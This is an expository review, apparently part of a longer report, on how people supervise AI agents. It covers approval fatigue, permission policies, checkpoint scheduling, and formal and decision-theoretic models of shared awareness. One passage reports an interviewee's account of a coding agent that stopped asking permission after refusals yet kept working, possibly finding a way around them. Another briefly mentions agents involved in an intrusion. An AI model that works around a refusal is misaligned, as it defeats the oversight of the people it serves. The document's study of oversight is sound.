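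A visible failure might also make people more alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the group with the gap, so this is weak evidence that a single success is enough to restore complacency. Over the whole experiment, participants caught silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure.

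The overall success rate of 39 per cent is a poor guide to other work, because the rate varied from 8 per cent for one task to 75 per cent for another. Some participants also treated the tasks as low stakes. More importantly for the dispute, Dissanayake and colleagues had everyone review finished code, so their study can't show whether people who approve each action would catch more than people who let the agent run.

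### What supervisors cannot see

Even attentive developers have a limited view of their agents' work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 73 per cent believed they fully understood what their agents were doing. Nearly half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at more length, said they understood this only partly or not at all.

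The users relied on what the agent left for them to inspect, such as changed files, logs and its stated reasoning. They were less sure how it decided when to ask permission or what happened to their data. An agent can start sub-agents to work on parts of a task in parallel, and one user could not tell what these were doing. Almost 63 per cent of survey respondents doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

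Refusing an agent's request may not prevent what the person was worried about. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. In the damaged town, the coordinator might refuse to send crew 3 through the school yard because a wall there is unsafe. The agent might then send the crew down the alley on the other side of the same wall, which would comply with her refusal but still put the crew at risk.

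AI developers, like individual users, can have a limited view of what their agents do. OpenAI did not attribute a July 2026 intrusion to its own agents until days after it happened.

Approval requests are only one way to supervise agents. Shipi Dhanorkar and two colleagues interviewed developers for *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, published in June 2026. Salerno and colleagues report that the study identified four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. In their own survey, about half of respondents set limits in advance, 69 per cent interrupted or redirected agents at work, and 52 per cent checked the result at the end. Forty per cent said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

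Each form of supervision has a weakness. Limits on an agent work even when nobody is watching, but only against dangers that somebody foresaw. Planning together can correct a misunderstood goal, but in earlier experiments, people who edited an agent's plan still trusted flawed plans. Live monitoring can stop harm in time if the supervisor is looking at the right moment. Reviewing the work later allows more thought, but it comes too late to prevent harm the agent has already caused.

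This is why automatic approval alone is such weak evidence of how well someone supervises. A developer who confines an agent to a sandbox (a sealed-off area where it can't damage anything else), keeps backups and studies the changes afterwards may be supervising better than one who clicks "allow" a hundred times. Some of Salerno's respondents seemed to direct their care sensibly. More than three-quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and almost two-thirds did so for unexpected requests. But a third said they had become less careful over time, a fifth approved by default, and one interviewee who had three hours to deliver something stopped reading.

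### Asking people less often

Security researchers say people have approval fatigue when they face so many requests that they stop considering them. As evidence of this, Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission requests. That rate alone does not show fatigue, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 93 per cent of requests if 93 per cent were harmless. To diagnose fatigue, one would have to know which requests people refused and whether they would have refused more at the start of the day.

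If fatigue is the problem, people should judge better when they get fewer requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested two ways of reducing the number of requests. Each of 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went further, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

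One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Person decides on everything | AI model screens first | Person writes rules first |
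|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions that people approved when asked | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Overreaching actions that went ahead in total | 40% | 46% | 60% |

The people who wrote rules gave the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually approved the action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Private information is the clearest case. None of the necessary actions involved it, so a "never" rule would not have blocked any of them, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

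Stricter people might have chosen "never", so the requests that still appeared went mainly to more lenient people. That could explain part of the high approval rate, but not the figures in the bottom row of the table, which include everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan cannot say why people approved more. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already made the dangerous decisions. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes people spent setting them up.

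The results from the group with the AI model are more informative about supervision by exception. The model passed all seven overreaching actions and only three necessary ones to people for review, which is close to ideal filtering. People still approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions, no better than the group that judged all 18 actions. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that let the most overreaching actions through.

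The experiment counted an action as "overreaching" if it fell outside the assigned task, whether or not people wanted it. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the call. The accounts and money were imaginary, and 18 actions in a couple of minutes can't tire people the way a working week can. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The experiment shows that reducing the number of requests is not enough to make people judge them better, but it doesn't disprove approval fatigue.

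### Checking partway through

An agent could stop for review at a few chosen points instead of asking about every action or waiting until the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) began with eight people trying existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip and editing images. When a result was wrong, they typically searched the agent's history from the beginning for the first mistake, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo everything after it. The longer an early mistake went unnoticed, the more work they had to throw away.

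The researchers then built a scheduler that weighs the time a check takes against the time it could save. They tested it on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5 per cent less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks.

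Nearly all the benefit came when mistakes happened early in a task, and the checks then cut the time by about 29 per cent. They cut it by about 2 per cent for mistakes in the middle and added 4.5 per cent for late ones. This makes sense because a mistake in the last step leaves almost nothing to redo.

This is good evidence that well-placed checks save time when people find the errors, but Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, not how often people found them. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. The simulated agents got each step right between 87.5 and 93 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, an agent completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35 per cent of the time. Supervisors of a more reliable agent would see far fewer errors and might check less carefully.

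A careless check could even do harm. Once a person has confirmed a step, the scheduler treats everything before it as correct and starts any later search for errors from there. If the coordinator confirms the crews' positions at noon without noticing that crew 3 is in the wrong place, and something goes wrong at four o'clock, she will search the afternoon's orders for a mistake made in the morning. In the trial with existing agents, the eight participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 attempts, even though they were looking for one.

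Some checks are worth making even if they save no time, such as one before the agent sends the only crane east. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. This would at least focus people's attention on the actions where a mistake is hardest to undo, though Yan's participants show that people might still approve a mistake.

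### Planting errors in real work

Nobody in these studies planted errors in the long, real tasks of experienced users and counted how many they caught. Without that, the rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns will go on supporting whichever side one already favours. Suppose that researchers plant errors in 50 of 1,000 turns, and that two developers on automatic approval both interrupt 90 times (the figures are invented):

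| | Interruptions in the 50 faulty turns | Interruptions in the 950 sound turns | Turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40 | 50 | 9% |
| Developer B | 5 | 85 | 9% |

Developer A has learned to step in only when something goes wrong. Developer B interrupts the agent's faulty turns barely more often than its sound ones but may feel just as much in control, and the two developers' usage records would look the same.

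The planted errors should be rare, because people who expect one in every task will behave like Zhou's participants. Most of the errors should pass the automatic checks. Some should be in the code and others in the agent's actions, such as reading a file it doesn't need, since checking one carefully doesn't guarantee checking the other carefully. Developers would have to agree beforehand to take part without knowing when errors would appear, and the researchers would have to keep the agent in a sandbox and remove every planted error before the code reached anyone else.

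Each developer should spend some weeks approving every action and others on automatic approval, in random order, so that the effect of the method isn't confused with differences between the people who choose it. If supervision by exception is a skill, experienced developers should catch at least as many serious errors on automatic approval as when they approve each step. If it is inattention, they should catch fewer but be at least as confident.

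To measure awareness as well as detection, the researchers would pick random moments to ask the developer SAGAT questions, such as which files the agent had changed, what it was about to do and what would break if it stopped now. Sometimes they would switch off the agent and ask the developer to finish the job.

Such a study would be large but not unreasonably so. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it, so planting one error a week for each developer would still keep errors rare. A hundred developers would encounter 800 errors in eight weeks, 400 under each method. That is about enough to distinguish detection rates of 40 and 50 per cent if each error counted as a separate test. A year-long study would be better, because by the end some developers might have lost the programming skill that let them catch errors in the first month.

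## Formal models of what each team member knows

The misunderstanding about the knocking under the school arose because one team member had a fact that the other lacked. In other misunderstandings, a member is also wrong about what a teammate knows. Suppose that at noon the rescue coordinator approves a plan for crew 2 to search sector 7 by two o'clock. At half past twelve a road closes, so the AI agent drops sector 7 from the plan and puts a notice on the screen. The coordinator is on the radio and misses it. At two she believes that crew 2 has searched the sector. The agent's software counts every notice as read, so it plans as if she knew that nobody had searched it.

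To describe this exactly, a model has to represent what each member believes about the town and about the other member's beliefs. It also has to show what each member expects next and how a message or a new plan changes the members' beliefs. An agent's "beliefs" here are whatever its stored data represent as true. Philosophers, logicians, computer scientists and engineers have developed four families of model that can do parts of this.

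### Situations that support information

Barwise and Perry, in *Situations and Attitudes*, set out situation theory, which they had developed at Stanford University from the late 1970s. (It is not the "situations theory" with which Humr and colleagues argued that AI cannot share awareness.) A situation is a limited part of the world, such as what a drone can see of sector 7 at two o'clock. Devlin and Rosenberg (2006), in *Information in the Study of Human Interaction*, write an item of information as a relation, the things it relates, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the relation holds:

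⟨⟨searched, crew 2, sector 7, 2 pm, 1⟩⟩

In situation theory, an infon is an item of information that is true or false of a situation, not by itself. The notation *s* ⊨ σ, read "*s* supports σ", means that situation *s* makes the infon σ factual. Perry (1998), in *Semantics, situation*, describes this relation as the theory's main concern.

A small situation leaves many questions unanswered. The drone's view of a roof supports neither the infon that somebody is in the cellar nor the infon that nobody is. The agent has no report of survivors at the school, but it would be wrong to treat this as a report that there are none.

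The theory also allows two members to classify the same scene differently. Devlin and Rosenberg's example is that Russians see two colours where Americans see two shades of blue. In the damaged town, the agent may classify a sector as searched once the drones have photographed every building, while the coordinator does so only when a crew has been inside. They can agree about everything in the photographs and still disagree about whether the sector counts as searched, and more photographs will not resolve the disagreement. Devlin and Rosenberg point out that people can communicate without identical concepts if their concepts overlap enough. The overlap here is enough unless someone is trapped where the drones cannot photograph them, such as in a cellar.

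One situation can carry information about another because of constraints, which are regularities such as "smoke means fire". A person who sees smoke learns that there is a fire only if she can recognise smoke and is attuned to the constraint. This can explain a failure of level 2 awareness (understanding). For example, a novice may see a crack in a wall and learn nothing from it because he is not attuned to the link between such cracks and collapse.

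The coordinator makes a different kind of error about sector 7. She is attuned to the constraint that if a sector is on the noon plan, a crew has searched it by two o'clock. She applies this constraint correctly, but it holds only while the plan stays the same.

*Situations, constraints and channels (update of chapter 4)* criticises the theory's foundations, arguing that replacing truth with "support" ties information to particular places but opens "an explanatory gap". Devlin and Rosenberg themselves describe infons as constructs that help an analyst, so there is no reason to expect to find them in the coordinator's head. The theory is perhaps most useful for checking that both members mean the same thing by "searched" before anyone builds a more mechanical model.

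### What holds after a sequence of actions

John McCarthy introduced the situation calculus in 1963 for computer programs that reason about the effects of actions, and he and Patrick Hayes expanded it in 1969. "Situation" has a different meaning here than in "situation awareness". In Raymond Reiter's later version, a situation is a history consisting of a starting point, *S*₀, and every action since. The expression do(*a*, *s*) stands for the history in which action *a* follows history *s*.

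For each fact that can change, the designer writes one rule. For whether a crew has searched sector *x*, it could be:

Searched(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) if and only if *a* = search(*x*) or Searched(*x*, *s*)

After any action, a crew has searched *x* if that action was searching *x* or if a crew had already searched it. The second condition addresses the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Without it, the designer would have to state separately that closing a bridge does not undo a search, that moving a crane does not either, and so on for every pair of actions and facts.

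Rules like this make projection a calculation. Suppose that the agent drops sector 7 and a crew then searches sector 8. The history is

do(search(8), do(drop(7), *S*₀)).

To find out whether a crew has searched sector 7, a program works backwards. The last action was not a search of sector 7, the action before it was not one either, and nobody had searched the sector at the start, so the answer is no. The coordinator has a different history in mind:

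do(search(8), do(search(7), *S*₀)).

Under the same rule, the answer is now yes. She and the agent agree about how every action works but disagree about one past event. A list of what had changed since noon would correct her error, but an explanation of the agent's planning method would not.

The calculus also has rules for when an action is possible. If a crew can leave only over an open road, a program can add "close the bridge" to the history and compute which crews can no longer leave. An experimenter could use such a model to prepare the answers to level 3 (projection) questions before an exercise starts.

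The basic calculus describes what happened but not what anyone believes, so the coordinator's mistaken history had to come from outside the model. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque later added a relation, adapted from epistemic logic, that specifies which histories a member considers possible.

### Beliefs as the states a member considers possible

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. In *The Stories of Logic and Information*, van Benthem and Martinez (2007) call this logic's notion of information "information as range". A person who knows little has to allow for a wide range of possible states of the world, and learning narrows the range.

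A Kripke model, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke, consists of a set of states, the facts that hold in each one, and a list for each member at each state. The list contains the states that the member considers possible there. A member believes a statement if it is true in every state on the list. Three states are enough for sector 7:

| State | What happened | Coordinator's list | Agent's list |
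|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | the plan stayed the same and crew 2 searched the sector | Searched | Searched |
| Missed (the actual state) | the agent dropped the sector and she missed the notice | Searched | Read |
| Read | the agent dropped the sector and she read the notice | Read | Read |

In the actual state, the coordinator's list contains only "Searched", so she believes that crew 2 searched the sector. The agent's list contains only "Read", so the agent believes that nobody did.

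To find what the coordinator believes about the agent, one follows her list to "Searched" and looks up the agent's list there. She believes that the agent also thinks the sector has been searched. Following the agent's list first leads to "Read", where the coordinator knows that nobody has searched the sector, so the agent believes that she knows this. Each member therefore believes that the other agrees, and neither has any reason to bring the matter up. Comparing only their beliefs about the town would not explain this silence.

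The coordinator has a false belief, which differs from uncertainty. If she were uncertain, her list would include both a state in which crew 2 searched the sector and one in which it did not. She would believe neither, so she could ask, and in a freeze test she would answer "I don't know". Instead, her list omits the actual state, so she answers "yes" and sees no need to check. Knowledge is stricter than belief because it requires the actual state to be on the member's list.

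Dynamic epistemic logic adds events and treats them in the same way as states. At half past twelve there were three candidate events: nothing changed, the agent dropped the sector and the coordinator read the notice, or the agent dropped the sector and the coordinator missed the notice. The third happened, but the coordinator considered only the first possible and the agent considered only the second. Combining the noon state with each event produces the three states in the table, so the model shows how the double misunderstanding came about. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (2025) develops event models for attention, which is limited when someone is also listening to a radio.

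*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) describes this logic as "a quasi standard" for reasoning about actions and beliefs with several agents. Planning programs use a single Kripke model for all the members because it is efficient. To predict the result of a sequence of actions, they update one starting model, action by action.

### When the truth is not on the list

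At ten past two, a crew leader says over the radio that nobody has searched sector 7. The simplest way to model a message that everyone hears and trusts is to delete every state in which the message is false. This deletes "Searched", which was the only state on the coordinator's list, so the list is now empty.

In the model, she believes whatever is true in every state on her list. Because the list is now empty, no state can count against any statement, so she believes both that the school is safe and that it is collapsing. Plain updating works well for an uncertain person, who keeps at least the true state, but fails for someone who had ruled the true state out.

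Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, among others, repaired this with plausibility models. The coordinator no longer throws away the states she disbelieves. She ranks all of them, and believes whatever holds in the most plausible states that remain. Suppose that she ranks four possibilities, starting with the most plausible:

1. Unchanged: the plan stayed the same and crew 2 searched sector 7.
2. Reordered: the agent moved some other sectors, and crew 2 searched sector 7.
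3. Postponed: nobody has searched sector 7 yet, but it is still on the plan.
4. Dropped: the agent took sector 7 off the plan, and nobody has searched it.

The last is true. What she comes to believe depends on the message:

| Message | Possibilities left | What she believes now |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | crew 2 has searched sector 7 |
| "Plan updated" | reordered, postponed, dropped | crew 2 has searched sector 7, and other sectors have moved |
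| "Nobody has searched sector 7" | postponed, dropped | a crew will search it later |
| "Sector 7 is off the plan" | dropped | nobody has searched it and nobody is going to |

After she receives the crew leader's message, her beliefs are consistent. The message is true and corrects her understanding of the past, but her projection of what comes next is still false, because she expects a crew to go there in the afternoon.

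Deleting states is too drastic if the crew leader might be mistaken. The coordinator could instead rank every state that fits his message above every state that doesn't, while still treating the lower ones as possible. If crew 2 then reports that it did search the sector, she can change her mind again. Sometimes she should give up a belief without adopting the opposite one. For example, if she learns that the search log is unreliable, she should stop believing that crew 2 searched sector 7, but she has no reason to believe that it didn't. Logicians call this belief contraction, the subject of *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026). In her ranking, she would raise the most plausible state in which crew 2 didn't search sector 7 until it tied with the one at the top.

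Ranking also has limits. It orders possibilities without giving their probabilities, and it helps only with the possibilities it includes. If it never occurred to her that the agent could drop a sector on its own, she has no fourth possibility to consider after ruling out the three she ranked.

### What "plan updated" tells the team

A fact is common knowledge in a team if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. (When members may be wrong, the exact term is common belief.) *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) writes this as a group operator, **C**. The operator holds for a statement if the statement is true in every state that can be reached from the actual state by moving to any state on any member's list of possible states, then to any state on any member's list there, and so on.

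In the three-state model, the coordinator's list leads to "Searched", a state in which the plan never changed. So a notice she missed does not even create a common belief that there is a new plan.

Now suppose that the words "plan updated" fill the screen until she presses a button, and that she and the agent both know the screen works this way. Once she presses it, it is common knowledge that the plan has changed, but not how. She assumes the most ordinary kind of change and still believes that crew 2 has searched sector 7, as the second line of the table of messages shows. If the agent's software records the button press as "coordinator informed", the agent also remains mistaken about what she believes.

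The notice should name the sector and tell the coordinator that nobody will search it. To find out whether she has understood, the agent needs a reply that only someone who understood could give. Pilots read back an air traffic controller's instructions for this reason. If the coordinator replies "seven not searched, no crew going", the agent has evidence about what she believes. A button press is weaker evidence because she could press the button without understanding the notice.

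Confirmations can't produce common knowledge if messages can get lost. Suppose the coordinator sends her reply over a poor radio link. She can't be sure it arrived, so the agent sends an acknowledgement, but the agent can't be sure that arrived either, and so on. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that no number of such messages is enough. This hardly matters here, because the coordinator only needs to know that nobody has searched the sector, and the agent only needs to know that she knows, or else keep reminding her. The later acknowledgements would matter more to two members who had to enter a building at the same moment and would die if one went in alone.

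### Comparing the machine with the operator's model of it

Engineers often need to find out, before anybody uses a machine, whether it will do things its operators do not expect. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, demonstrated a way to do this on a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators of DC-9 and MD-88 jets.

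An air traffic controller had told one crew to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that stops the climb at the chosen height. Shortly before the aircraft got there, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly, and this disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode, so nothing limited the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft went through its altitude. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only warning had been that the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small window.

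Rushby described the autopilot as a state machine, meaning a set of states and rules for moving between them. The machine needed only two variables: which of four modes the autopilot was in, and whether the capture function was armed. A pilot might plausibly believe that the function, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off, so Rushby wrote a second state machine to represent that belief. He then required the two machines to give the same result for whether the aircraft would stop at the chosen altitude. A model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events, took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that broke this requirement. In it, the pilot arms the function, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then changes the rate of climb.

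Repairing the design was harder than finding the fault. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed the same case by hand and suggested two changes to the autopilot, warning that these might conflict with other aims of the design. When Rushby put the changes into his model, the checker found a new mismatch, because telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude now disarmed the capture function. He reversed that part, and the checker found another mismatch, because pressing the capture button a second time close to the target altitude no longer cancelled the capture. After one more change, the two machines agreed in all seven states that the model could reach. The checker quickly found mismatches that people easily miss even in a system of seven states, and real systems have many more.

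Rushby also modeled faulty memory by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief about the capture function at any moment. As expected, the checker found mismatches everywhere. He then added a light that was on exactly when the function was armed, and had the pilot correct her belief from the light before every action. With this correction, the two machines agreed after each of her actions, which is when she has to predict what will follow.

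The rescue case has the same structure. One variable records whether sector 7 is on the plan, and another records whether the coordinator thinks it is. When she approves the plan, both become true. When a road closes, the agent's replanning can make the first false without changing the second. A checker would immediately report "approve plan, road closes" as a sequence that can leave her with a false belief. A "plan updated" light would not fix the design, because she couldn't tell from it whether sector 7 was still on the plan. A mark on each sector of the map showing whether it is still on the plan would fix it, if she looked at the mark before each decision.

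Sometimes training can't help. Rushby cites Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann's example of an autopilot whose displays could make it impossible for pilots to predict accurately what some of their actions would do. Even a pilot who understood the logic perfectly would have to guess if the display looked the same in two modes that respond differently to the same action.

Nobody can look up a pilot's mental model, but Rushby needs only a plausible one, from a training manual or a human factors expert, because his aim is to find designs that make errors more likely, not to describe a particular pilot. A mismatch between the design and a natural expectation is a good reason to change the design, but finding no mismatch doesn't show that real pilots will never be surprised. Rushby writes that he has no idea whether his specification matches the real autopilot, and that his method covers only a small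 part of what goes on in an operator's mind.

Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, review many uses of formal verification and point out that the proof applies to a suitably scaled model of the system. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, therefore combined the exhaustive search of model checking with simulation, which can follow continuous changes such as a climb.

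An agent that has learned to plan from data is harder to model, because nobody can write down its modes in a few lines. But engineers wrote the software around it, and that software does have modes. The agent may have to ask before it dispatches a crew or be free to go ahead, and it may be running or paused. A coordinator who thinks the agent will ask, when a colleague has switched it to automatic dispatch, is in much the same position as the captain at 5,000 feet. A model checker can search for sequences of events that lead to this mistake.

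### Choosing between them

| Model | What it represents well | What it represents badly | What an experimenter has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation theory | partial information; different ways of classifying a scene | how beliefs change step by step | what each member means by words such as "searched" |
| Situation calculus | effects of actions; projection | beliefs, unless one adds them | which actions each member thinks have happened |
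| Epistemic logic with plausibility | beliefs about beliefs; messages | people who fail to draw conclusions | how each member ranks the possibilities |
| State machines | modes; unexpected sequences of events | detailed plans; beliefs about beliefs | what the operator expects each action to do |

Epistemic logic expresses the most about a team, but it idealises the members. If the bridge is closed and is crew 3's only way out in every state a member considers possible, then in the model that member believes crew 3 cannot get out. Real people often know both facts without combining them, which is how level 2 awareness fails. A standard Kripke model can't represent this failure. Some logicians have added a separate record of what a member is aware of, but someone then has to supply that record too. Situation theory represents the failure better, since a person who is not attuned to a constraint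 learns nothing from it.

Computation is a problem for every model meant to be run by a program. If a crew has or hasn't searched each of 40 sectors, there are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, more than a trillion. In 2002 Rushby called it routine to examine tens of millions of states one by one, and said that methods that treat sets of states together could often handle vastly more. The usual remedy is abstraction, such as leaving out the other 39 sectors when the question is only about sector 7.

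An agent planning with beliefs might want a sequence of actions after which the coordinator knows that sector 7 is unsearched and crew 2 knows that she knows. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) addresses whether such a sequence exists. In general, this question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. This is because an unlimited sequence of actions can keep adding beliefs about beliefs. The question becomes decidable under some restrictions, for example if whether an action can take place depends only on facts and not on anyone's beliefs.

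Recent work tries to speed up planning in the manageable cases. The 2025 paper on scaling trains a graph neural network to guide the planner towards promising sequences. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) deals with robots that cannot talk to one another. Each robot chooses its goal partly from what it believes about the others' goals and beliefs. Two drones on opposite sides of a hill could divide up the sectors this way. This is easier between robots than with a human coordinator, because a designer can give all the robots the same method of reasoning, which gives each a good model of the others.

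The coordinator's beliefs have to come from experiments, and ordinary freeze tests supply only some of them. If the experimenter asks her whether a crew has searched sector 7, her answer shows what holds in the states she finds most plausible. To get the next rank, the experimenter has to add a supposition: "If it turned out that nobody had searched sector 7, what would you think had happened?" If she says "the crew must be running late", she ranks "postponed" above "dropped". Asking again with that answer ruled out gives the rank below.

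An experimenter can also ask each member about the other, putting "Does the agent believe sector 7 has been searched?" to the coordinator and "Has the coordinator been told?" to the agent. Nesting such questions more than two or three layers deep is probably not useful. Each question may also give the coordinator a new idea. When asked what would follow if the agent had dropped a sector, she learns that it can drop one. The experimenter should therefore ask that question at the end of an exercise, or ask only some of the participants and compare them with the rest to check whether the questions changed what people did.

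## Formal models of choice, reliance and risk

The logics of belief can show that the rescue coordinator and her AI agent disagree about a sector, but not whether it is worth delaying a crew to find out who is right. That depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. Models from psychology, decision theory and game theory add these probabilities and payoffs. People often make the same choice for different reasons, and these models can show experimenters which measurement would distinguish those reasons.

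### Sensitivity and bias as numbers

Signal detection theory assumes that each sector produces evidence of danger, which can be weak or strong. Hazardous sectors tend to produce stronger evidence than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap, so a person or machine needs a threshold for reporting a hazard. In the standard version, both ranges are bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from the hit rate *H* (the share of hazards that the detector reports) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of safe sectors that it reports as hazardous):

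*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28. An agent with 90 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms therefore has a *d*′ of about 2.56. Its response bias, *c*, is zero, which means it favours neither warning nor staying silent. An agent with 95 per cent hits and 18 per cent false alarms has the same *d*′, so it distinguishes hazards from safe ground equally well, but its *c* of about −0.37 means it is more inclined to warn.

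Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best threshold:

β* = [(1 − *P*)/*P*] × [(value of a correct "safe" − value of a false alarm)/(value of a hit − value of a miss)]

*P* is the share of sectors that are hazardous. The detector should report a hazard when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to occur in a hazardous sector as in a safe one. In the coordinator's district (20 per cent hazardous, with +10 points for entering a safe sector and −100 for a hazardous one), β* is (0.8/0.2) × (10/100) = 0.4, so the agent should warn even when the evidence slightly favours safety. The agent with more false alarms has almost exactly this threshold. The coordinator averages about 5.6 points per sector if she obeys it, compared with 5.2 if she obeys the unbiased agent.

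If she has evidence of her own, she needs two thresholds, which I calculate here by assuming that her errors and the agent's are independent. When the unbiased agent gives no warning, she should hold a crew back only if what she sees is at least 3.6 times as likely in a hazardous sector as in a safe one. When it warns, she should send a crew only if what she sees is more than 22 times as likely in a safe sector as in a hazardous one. The gap between her thresholds shows how much weight she gives the agent, and a single value of *c* can hide this. For example, when the AI was highly reliable, Elder's bettors were more likely to follow its advice to pass but not its advice to bet, and their overall bias did not change.

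### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the agent has given no warning about a sector. The coordinator can send a crew straight in, or spend 1 point on an inspection that never misses a hazard. If the agent misses 10 per cent of hazards, 2.7 per cent of the sectors without a warning are hazardous. An inspection prevents a loss of 100 points in those sectors, so it saves 2.7 points on average and is worth making. If the agent misses only 1 per cent of hazards, the chance of a hazard falls to 0.28 per cent. The inspection then saves only 0.28 points on average and isn't worth making. The inspection breaks even at a miss rate of about 3.6 per cent.

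A coordinator who stops inspecting because the agent has improved may therefore be reasoning well, but to an observer she looks the same as one who has become complacent. An experimenter could tell them apart by announcing that the agent now misses 5 per cent of hazards, or by deducting only a tenth of a point for each inspection. The coordinator who was reasoning well would start inspecting again in either case.

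But she also learned from her inspections how good the agent was. Suppose an unannounced update raises its miss rate from 1 to 10 per cent. In a shift of 40 sectors, 8 are hazardous, and the agent now misses an average of 0.8 of them. If she were still inspecting every sector that had no warning, she would almost certainly find a miss within ten shifts. If she has stopped, she can learn of the change only from accidents. Suppose also that one hazardous entry in ten injures someone, and that the loss of 100 points is the average over all such entries. There is then a 45 per cent chance that ten shifts pass without an injury, leaving her with no reason to suspect anything.

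She might not learn the right lesson from an accident either. After a defeat, players in Parakh and Feigh's experiment tended to blame one of their two AI advisers, often the wrong one. In the easy games the advisers were poorly trained, and in the others they were fully trained. Because the games' difficulty and the advisers' competence changed together, the experiment can't show how well people notice that an adviser has become worse.

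The coordinator could keep inspecting a random quarter of the sectors that have no warning. While the agent is good, she loses about 5 points a shift by doing this, after subtracting the losses the inspections prevent. If the agent gets worse, she has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one miss within ten shifts. An unnoticed deterioration leads to a loss of 72 points a shift. A single miss would be a reason to inspect more, but it would not prove that the agent had changed, since she would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding a miss within ten shifts even if the agent were still good.

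### Following the agent in the wrong cases

Researchers often call reliance on an AI appropriate if people accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition mixes up two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

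They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its answer differs from the one she would have given alone. They then compare her with an ideal user who sees the same information, knows how often each of the two answers is right in each kind of case, and chooses the better one. The earlier example of 100 sectors shows how this works. The coordinator and the agent gave the same right answer for 60 sectors and the same wrong answer for 10. They disagreed about the other 30, which might divide up like this:

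| | Disagreements | Agent right | Coordinator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Smoke | 14 | 5 | 9 |

An ideal user follows the agent when the view is clear and the coordinator's own judgement when there is smoke. That gives 24 right answers among the 30 disagreements and 84 in total. The coordinator follows the agent in 16 of the 30, as the ideal user does, so her level of reliance is perfect. But they are not the same 16, and she gets only 78 right in total. A colleague who always follows the agent gets 80 right. The colleague relies on the agent too much, and choosing different cases could not help, because someone who follows the agent every time has no other cases to choose.

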